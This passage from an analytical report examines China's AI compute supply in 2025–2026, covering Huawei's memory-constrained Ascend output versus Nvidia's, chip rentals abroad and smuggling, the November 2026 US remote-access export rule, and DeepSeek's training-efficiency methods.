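In September 2025 they predicted that Huawei would run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of the year. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have produced more than 5 million with enough memory for every die that SMIC could make. They also noted that Chinese trade negotiators had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or access to TSMC. That fits their account, although the negotiators may also have asked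 for what they thought they could get.

CXMT already makes about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month. To turn this memory into HBM, a manufacturer grinds the dies thin, etches vertical channels through them, fills the channels with copper and bonds the dies into a stack. A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has a 96% chance of success, 72% of the stacks will work, but only 27% will if the chance is 85%.

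Only 20 to 30% of the HBM3E made by the Chinese memory maker CXMT is usable, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). HBM3E is the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, but in tests CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. CXMT nevertheless planned to start limited production by the end of 2026. On 25 November, Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

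The export controls also cover some of the tools for making HBM, but they have gaps. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. It was still not on the US list of restricted companies in September 2025, and it could buy machines for making the vertical channels from Japanese suppliers. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

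For now, Chinese chip designers are paying heavily for memory. Popa reports that foreign HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%.

Huawei also designed a chip that needs less of the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR's delivers 1.6, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu announced that all the new chips would have HBM designed by Huawei, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is really HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies. Epoch thinks Huawei probably used something closer to the memory in phones and laptops,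 which CXMT can make in large quantities.

The 950PR suits the part of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, because the chip can handle all the words at once, as in training. Huawei intends the 950DT for generating the answer, which needs much more memory bandwidth.

### Packaging

To package a chip, a factory mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring. China is relatively strong at packaging. Foreign chip companies have outsourced it to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, and American export controls don't cover many of the necessary tools. But one bad connection can waste two good dies and all the memory. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the 2.4 million stacks in the example above would yield 240,000 working chips.

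Packaging will matter more in later chip generations. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process will probably fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both make failures more likely.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

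Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip production from the available memory. It worked out how much memory each source could supply, divided that by the amount each type of chip needs, and converted the chips to H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
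| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 and the 910C about three quarters, so Huawei's total would equal 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimates.

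SemiAnalysis had predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. The two analyses give similar estimates of how many chips could be made with Chinese HBM, 250,000 to 300,000 in one and 240,000 in the other. Epoch AI's total is much higher mainly because half of it is 950PRs. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for running leading models at scale.

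The total of 1.5 million Huawei accelerators for 2026 is plausible but may be too high. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of the year, which leaves about 930,000 for the second half, when Tom's Hardware expected the 950PR to ship in full volume. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM look doubtful, since Downing found no volume production as late as November. Without them, Huawei's output would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.3%.

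The Council on Foreign Relations made a similar comparison around December 2025. It assumed two levels of chip production and did not model the supply of memory. In its median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1% in 2027. In its high case, Huawei makes twice as many chips and produces 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

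Most of the difference comes from the number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between the Council's two cases, and its percentage is roughly halfway too. The Council also assumed that Nvidia would make 6.75 million chips, 14% more than Epoch AI estimated, which lowers Huawei's share. For 2025, the Council treated 800,000 Ascend chips as an aggressive assumption, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both consider that the most likely number. The Council's high case is therefore the better guide to 2025.

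Both analyses leave out other companies. Including them would probably widen the gap, because Google's chips would add more to the American total than chips from Cambricon, Huawei's largest domestic rival, would add to the Chinese total. The Council calculated that Google's chips provided about 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and that 300,000 Cambricon chips would provide 12% as much as Huawei's in the Council's high case.

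### From scarce memory to slow chips

To see how the bottleneck will change, Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It calculated Nvidia's total advantage by multiplying its advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
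| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

As CXMT expands, memory becomes much less of a limit, but over the same two years Nvidia moves to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Huawei would still make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for much of inference, Huawei's share would rise from 1.4% to 3.2%.

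These forecasts depend heavily on Nvidia's future designs. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip for 2028, will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. More memory per chip would shrink Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte and reduce the number of chips Nvidia could make. If dies or packaging are scarcer than memory, Huawei's output would be lower than Epoch AI estimates.

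Even if China expanded memory production very rapidly, Huawei would still produce far less computing power than Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

In the long term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it hopes to fit as many transistors into a given area as a 1.4-nanometre process would, without EUV machines. Bonding two dies requires their copper contacts to line up almost perfectly, and most of the tools for this are free of export controls. Huawei is starting with phone processors and plans to bring the technique to Ascend chips in 2030.

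Yield will be a serious problem, because both dies in a stack have to work. With the defect density in the example above, about half of two-die stacks of phone processors would work, but only 1 or 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia is also expected to start stacking its processor dies in 2028, using a more advanced process. Huawei has since announced that it will release its next generations of chips sooner, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), so some of these dates may come earlier.

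### Buyers and chips in late 2026

Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August 2026. In September, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Buyers therefore faced the waits of more than a year that Kok and colleagues described in November.

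Cambricon has also run into supply problems, and its third-quarter sales missed expectations as chips became harder to get. In May, Morgan Stanley projected that Huawei would have 62% of the market for Chinese-made accelerators in 2026 and Cambricon 14%, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. The two companies compete for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory.

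Morgan Stanley found that two of the newest Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690, can generate 50 to 150% more tokens per second than Nvidia's H20. The result probably depends on the task, since the 950PR has less than half the H20's memory bandwidth. But the 950 is far behind the chips that American companies buy. Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, nearly seven times as many as the 950. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, until the Ascend 970 comes out in late 2028.

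### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei argues that it can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips. Linking more chips works up to a point, and Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems.

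Huawei's systems use a lot of electricity and space. The CloudMatrix does about 300 quadrillion operations a second at 16 bits but draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware. Since it is almost twice as fast, it uses a little over twice as much power per operation. China has plenty of electricity, so it can probably supply the extra power. The SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets and does 16 quintillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, while a planned Nvidia system does 18 quintillion in five cabinets, according to Peddie in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*.

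Networking is a harder problem. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei cannot provide that for 8,192 chips, so it connects them in layers, and data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. The advertised speed of 1 terabyte a second is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and data may reach a distant chip at a much lower rate. Huawei has not published measurements of the difference.

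The loss depends on the model and the software. Many recent models contain sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. If the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, a SuperPoD could run such a model well.

Systems with more chips also fail more often. Suppose each chip, with its cables and optical parts, fails once in ten years on average. A system of 8,192 chips would then have a failure about every 11 hours. A system of about 1,200 B300s, with the same peak speed at 4 bits, would have a failure about every three days. Operators can save their work often and keep spare chips ready, but both take up computing power.

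Linking chips together does not increase the number that Huawei can make. One planned system, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, combines 64 SuperPoDs and would need about 524,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 of them in 2026, including those with smuggled memory.

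## Chips rented abroad and chips smuggled in

Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so Chinese companies also depend on Nvidia chips that the US government wants to keep from them. They rent some of these chips in other countries, which was legal until November 2026, and smugglers bring others into China. Rented chips are easier to lose, because the US government can press a data-centre operator in Malaysia to cut off a Chinese customer but cannot switch off a smuggled server already in a Chinese data centre.

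### Why renting was legal

American export controls apply when someone sends a chip to another country or passes it to a new user abroad. When engineers in Beijing log in to a server in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

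From October 2023, ByteDance needed a licence to install H100s in its own Malaysian data centre. But an American or Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence, install them in Malaysia and rent them to ByteDance, because the rules covered who owned a chip and where it was, not who used it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted this business indirectly by limiting how many chips most countries could import. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts the limit at roughly 50,000 H100s per country between 2025 and 2027, although cloud companies vetted by the US government could have built more. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and data centre construction continued. Much of it was in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had land and electricity for large data centres,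 while Singapore was restricting new ones. Chinese companies also rented in Thailand, Indonesia and Japan.

The US government could not easily track any of this, because cloud companies did not have to report who their customers were. ChinaTalk attributes the wide range of its estimate partly to this lack of reporting and calls for a rule requiring providers to identify their customers, as banks must.

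### Tencent's deal with Oracle

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had leased about 100,000 advanced AI chips from the American cloud company Oracle for five years. The price was about $7 billion, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). The chips are in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia. The lease was Tencent's largest overseas lease with an American provider, and export rules at the time allowed it.

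A card-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. Over five years, 100,000 chips provide 4.38 billion card-hours, so Tencent would pay about $1.60 for each. It pays about 30% of the total, or $2.1 billion, in advance. At an interest rate of 8%, that makes the deal as expensive as paying $1.70 an hour over the five years.

That hourly cost is still 43% below standard H100 rents, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026), implying a standard rent of about $2.80. Any customer could expect a discount for renting so many chips for so long and paying a large part in advance, so the low price may have nothing to do with Tencent being Chinese.

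The real discount depends on which chips Tencent gets, and that is unknown. Neither company has confirmed the deal, and Oracle rents out both Nvidia and AMD accelerators, as Patrizio (2026) points out in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*. The table shows how much the discount varies by chip.

| If all the chips were | H100-equivalents | Price per card-hour | Price per H100-equivalent hour |
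| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100s or H200s | 100,000 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| B200s | 230,000 | $1.60 | $0.69 |
| B300s | 250,000 | $1.60 | $0.64 |

Tencent's executives have said that new computing power would go first to training larger versions of Hunyuan, the company's family of AI models, and then to running them. Tencent's cloud business could later rent out the rest. Because the chips are spread over several sites, Tencent may not be able to use all 100,000 for one training run.

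In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent's cash flow was negative for the first time in more than a decade, at minus 13.8 billion yuan (about $2.06 billion). The chief financial officer attributed this to spending on AI infrastructure and advance payments for computing power. The advance to Oracle alone would be about as large as that deficit, though Tencent may have paid it in a different quarter.

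### How much Chinese companies rent

Before Washington changed the rules, the think tank IFP projected that Chinese companies would have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) repeats these figures from the South China Morning Post.

The projection for 2026 is plausible because a few deals account for most of it. According to one forecast from early 2026, ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle would reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100s, by the summer. Tencent's Oracle lease would add 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, and its 15,000 B200s in Japan would add another 34,000. The three total 760,000 to 910,000 H100-equivalents, if Oracle finished the ByteDance cluster as planned.

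The projection for 2027 is much less certain, since it depends on data centres that operators had yet to fill. It does show how much rented computing power Chinese companies stood to lose. Renting would add 1.8 million H100-equivalents in one year, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the entire 2026 output of Huawei, China's largest chip supplier.

### Evidence of smuggling

In December 2026, SemiAnalysis reported in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they use, had ended up in China. That is probably more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025.

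An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, and one with eight B300s draws about 14. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, or about 860,000 B300s, which have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s. These numbers would be somewhat lower if SemiAnalysis included the electricity for cooling. Its estimate also covers most of 2026, when smugglers had newer and faster chips to sell, so it does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's. If it is right, China had considerably more computing power at home than the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in April.

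SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. Nanos and colleagues explain that most of this gap arises because Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but it would be just as wide if all of them were ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

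The servers' average price is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia by their number and got $350,000 to $450,000 each. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that, while a server with eight H200s would cost $480,000 at the roughly $60,000 a chip that a Chinese university paid in October. The average rose sharply in 2026 and passed the average for servers going to the United States. AI servers therefore probably account for most of the value.

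Even so, a high price does not prove that a shipment was illegal. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China under licence in one quarter, and customs figures are not broken down into licensed and smuggled chips. The average price per unit can also be misleading if some importers declare a whole rack of equipment as one unit.

The public statistics also cover only a small part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.28 to 0.39 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate has to come from earlier years, private data, and re-exports through the United States. SemiAnalysis believes these re-exports are the largest source. It sells the private data to subscribers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and outsiders cannot easily check the total.

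Claims about individual companies are even harder to verify. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such a scheme, which it called far-fetched, and promised to follow up any tip. Neither statement is conclusive. Nvidia has good reason to play down smuggling, and it may not know where a server goes after a distributor resells it.

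Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but of much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. The alleged $2.6 billion scheme that led ChinaTalk to raise its figure would amount to about 52,000 chips at $400,000 a server, roughly ten times as many. Investigators find only an unknown share of the smuggling, so these cases set a minimum for the total but give little indication of how much higher it is.

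### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced restrictions on renting chips abroad on 16 November 2026, and they took effect three days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes them as the first policy response to a scandal over Nvidia's links to a Singapore firm that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

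The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to Chinese customers. The rule still does not treat renting as an export, but controls it through the hardware, which BIS already had the power to regulate. Officials will decide each application on its merits, whereas most chip exports to China itself have faced a presumption of denial.

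A customer counts as Chinese if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China, Hong Kong or Macau. The same test applies to other countries under a US arms embargo. The rules therefore cover a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. They also cover indirect access through a middleman. Suppliers and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the score BIS has used for chips since 2022. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s (95 standard servers), or about 300 B300s measured by their 16-bit speed. The unenforced Diffusion Rule would have let an entire country import 66 times as much. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to linked data centres that share work and data as a single system, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting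 a system between buildings.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese company later. Centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS sees a higher risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. The Commerce Department can add more countries. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but the exemption does not cover centres that serve Chinese customers. The table shows how both requirements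 apply in some typical cases.

| Destination of the chips | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of Chinese customers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Malaysian company's centre in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | Yes | No |
| An American company's centre in Malaysia, no Chinese customers | No, with reports | No |
| An American company's centre in Malaysia, renting 100,000 chips to Tencent | No, with reports | Yes |
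| A Japanese company's centre in Japan, renting 15,000 B200s to Tencent | No | Yes |

Oracle's American headquarters therefore does not protect its business with Tencent. Even if the 100,000 chips are only H100s, they are about 130 times the limit.

### What the rule leaves open

Chinese companies may still be able to rent large clusters inside the United States. The text is ambiguous, since its summary refers to "overseas data centers" but its background section to data centres "wherever located". However, the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and supplying a chip from an American company to a data centre in Texas is none of these. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

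A Chinese company could also stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites. These would be of little use for training, because unconnected sites cannot easily share one job. At 40% of their peak speed, the 700 H100s at one site would do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, far less than a leading model now takes. The sites would be more useful for inference, since each can run its own copy of the finished model. The rule is therefore a much greater obstacle to training large models abroad than to running them.

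BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs many chips for this purpose. The same accelerators can train a language model, so officials would have to check both who rents a cluster and what it is used for.

The rule also doesn't stop a foreign company from running a Chinese model for its own customers. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Bresnick (2026) objects in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give these models a way to spread around the world. A cloud company in Singapore that offers such a model to Indonesian businesses supplies no computing power to a Chinese customer, but the Chinese developer gains users without having to find the chips to serve them.

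Enforcement is another weak point, because a supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customers, although it must make serious inquiries. The operator of a data centre that is already full may also give less weight to a threat to its future chip supply than to a large current contract. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the limit and on how linked centres are added up. The firm also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. In Congress, supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to give BIS power to control remote use directly, rather than through chip shipments.

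### Suppliers and lenders pull back

Suppliers reportedly halted deliveries before the first licence decisions. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to a report in Korea's Chosun Biz that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers in the region that they could not deliver servers already on order. If the halt applied to every customer, it went further than the rule, which still allows deliveries under licence and to American companies.

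Nvidia also demanded that its cloud partners serve at least 51% non-Chinese customers. For a large provider, this limit is much looser than the government's. A company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers and meet Nvidia's condition, but it would still need a licence to rent them more than about 760. The condition mainly affects companies that depend on one Chinese client. ByteDance provided nearly 75% of British cloud company Nscale's 2025 sales, according to Dina. If Nvidia measured the share by revenue, a company in that position would have to find many new customers or give up much of its Chinese business.

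Banks have put loans for data centres with Chinese tenants on hold, and some operators are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Developers typically borrow against a tenant's promised rent. Once the tenant needs the US government's permission to stay, the lender can no longer rely on that rent, even if the contract runs for five years. Projects can therefore stall before officials refuse any licences, so capacity is unlikely to grow to the projected 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

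ByteDance and Tencent rent most of the known computing power that Chinese companies already use abroad, and both rent it from Oracle. If officials don't grant Oracle licences before 17 February, Chinese companies could lose several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, which Huawei has no spare output to replace.

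## What a chip shortage does to model training

A lab with fewer chips has to train a model for longer or train a smaller one. A simple formula gives the trade-off:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a large training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four years on 10,000 H100s and about five months on 100,000. The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using their 16-bit speeds and the same utilisation.

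| Chip | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Time with 10,000 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 1.6 years | 2 months |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 4 years | 5 months |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 5.3 years | 6 months |
| Nvidia H20 | about 148 | 27 years | 2.7 years |

A four-year run makes little sense, because chips improve in the meantime. Nvidia's chips have doubled in speed about every 1.43 years, so a lab that waited two years and then bought the same number of new chips would finish about half a year earlier than one that started right away. In practice, a lab short of chips plans a smaller run. In five months, 10,000 H100s can do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the run in the example.

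### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes fixed utilisation, but utilisation usually falls as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging results. If exchanging results takes as long as calculating them, and the chips don't do both at once, they calculate only half the time.

Failures are also more serious in training than in inference, because one broken chip can stop the whole run. Engineers then have to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If each chip fails once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every nine hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 53 minutes. If each failure sets the run back ten minutes, the smaller cluster loses 2% of its time and the larger one nearly a fifth.

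A training run can go wrong even when every chip works. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its models of that name, describes sudden jumps in the model's errors during training. Going back to an earlier copy of the model helped only until the jumps returned. DeepSeek found a remedy that slowed training by about 20%, and limited the slowdown by switching the remedy on only after a jump.

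Before the final run, researchers also train many smaller models to compare designs. A lab with few chips has to test fewer ideas or use even smaller models, which are a less reliable guide to how a large one will behave.

A model first learns to predict text in pre-training, then learns to follow instructions and solve problems in post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so memory bandwidth often limits it more than the peak speed in the formula does. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate versions this way for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

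Serving models to customers (inference) takes chips that could be used for training. In February 2025, after a surge of new users, DeepSeek temporarily stopped selling credit for its API and blamed a shortage of server resources. Companies can ease this conflict by giving each job the chips that suit it. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman.

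### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of a strong model that a Chinese lab trained on a small cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the time for each training stage and the cost at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | Card-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
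| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek found that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

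Rearranging the formula gives the utilisation. A model does about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or six in total. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so its pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip therefore did about 343 trillion useful operations a second, 35% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so the actual utilisation was below 35%.

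DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the official training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the development of R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. The figure assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour. At $30,000 a chip, buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million.

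One of the excluded experiments checked that 8-bit training worked. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger was similar in size to V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. Training it in both 8-bit and 16-bit would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of V3's pre-training compute.

V3 is good evidence that 2,048 weakened chips were enough to train a competitive model at the end of 2024. But the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example above is about 150 times as large as V3's, and would take DeepSeek's cluster more than 22 years at the same speed.

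### How DeepSeek saved computing power

The biggest saving came from mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. In most of DeepSeek-V3's layers, a router chooses eight of 256 experts. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or 5.5%. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need 18 times as much arithmetic, though it would probably also perform better.

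This design still requires all 671 billion parameters to fit in the chips' memory, and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while others sit idle. DeepSeek therefore adjusts each expert's score slightly, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused.

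DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. During inference, a model normally keeps a long list of numbers for each earlier token in a key-value cache. V3 stores a much shorter list and reconstructs what it needs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, enough to fit about 15 times as much text into the same memory. This does little for pre-training, but it reduces the hardware needed for inference, including generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

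V4 compresses the cache further. Some of its layers merge the entries of every four tokens into one and then use only the most relevant merged entries, while others merge the entries of every 128 tokens. With a million tokens of preceding text, V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needs 27% as much arithmetic per new token and 10% as much cache as the earlier V3.2.

Using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations and halves the memory those numbers take up. But an 8-bit format can represent only a narrow range of values. If engineers scale a whole table of numbers to fit its largest value, one extreme value can shrink the small ones to zero. DeepSeek instead scaled the numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in one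 test, so it moved the running totals to more precise circuits at regular intervals. The training error of the two trial models stayed within 0.25% of that of their 16-bit versions.

The fourth method dealt with the slow links. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. NVLink carried 160 gigabytes a second within a server, but the network between servers carried only 50, so communication took about as long as calculation. DeepSeek's scheduling system, DualPipe, ran two streams of work through the chips, so a chip could calculate for one stream while data for the other was in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers.

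Overlapping computation with communication in this way hid nearly all the delay from sending data between experts, but the programmers had to reserve 20 of each chip's processing blocks, about 15% of them, for moving data. Even so, DeepSeek had largely overcome the handicap that the 2022 export rule imposed on its chips. A cut in raw speed, as in the H20, is much harder to work around, because hiding communication delays doesn't make the arithmetic faster.

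*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), an analysis by Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, argues that scarcity probably encouraged these advances. That is plausible for the work on slow links, which an American lab with ordinary H100s needed less, but less convincing for mixture of experts, which Google researchers had developed years earlier without such a shortage. DeepSeek also published its methods, so labs with far more chips can use them.

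DeepSeek later used these methods to train V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. The old cluster of 2,048 H800s could have done that in a little over five months at the speed it trained V3.

### Training on Chinese chips

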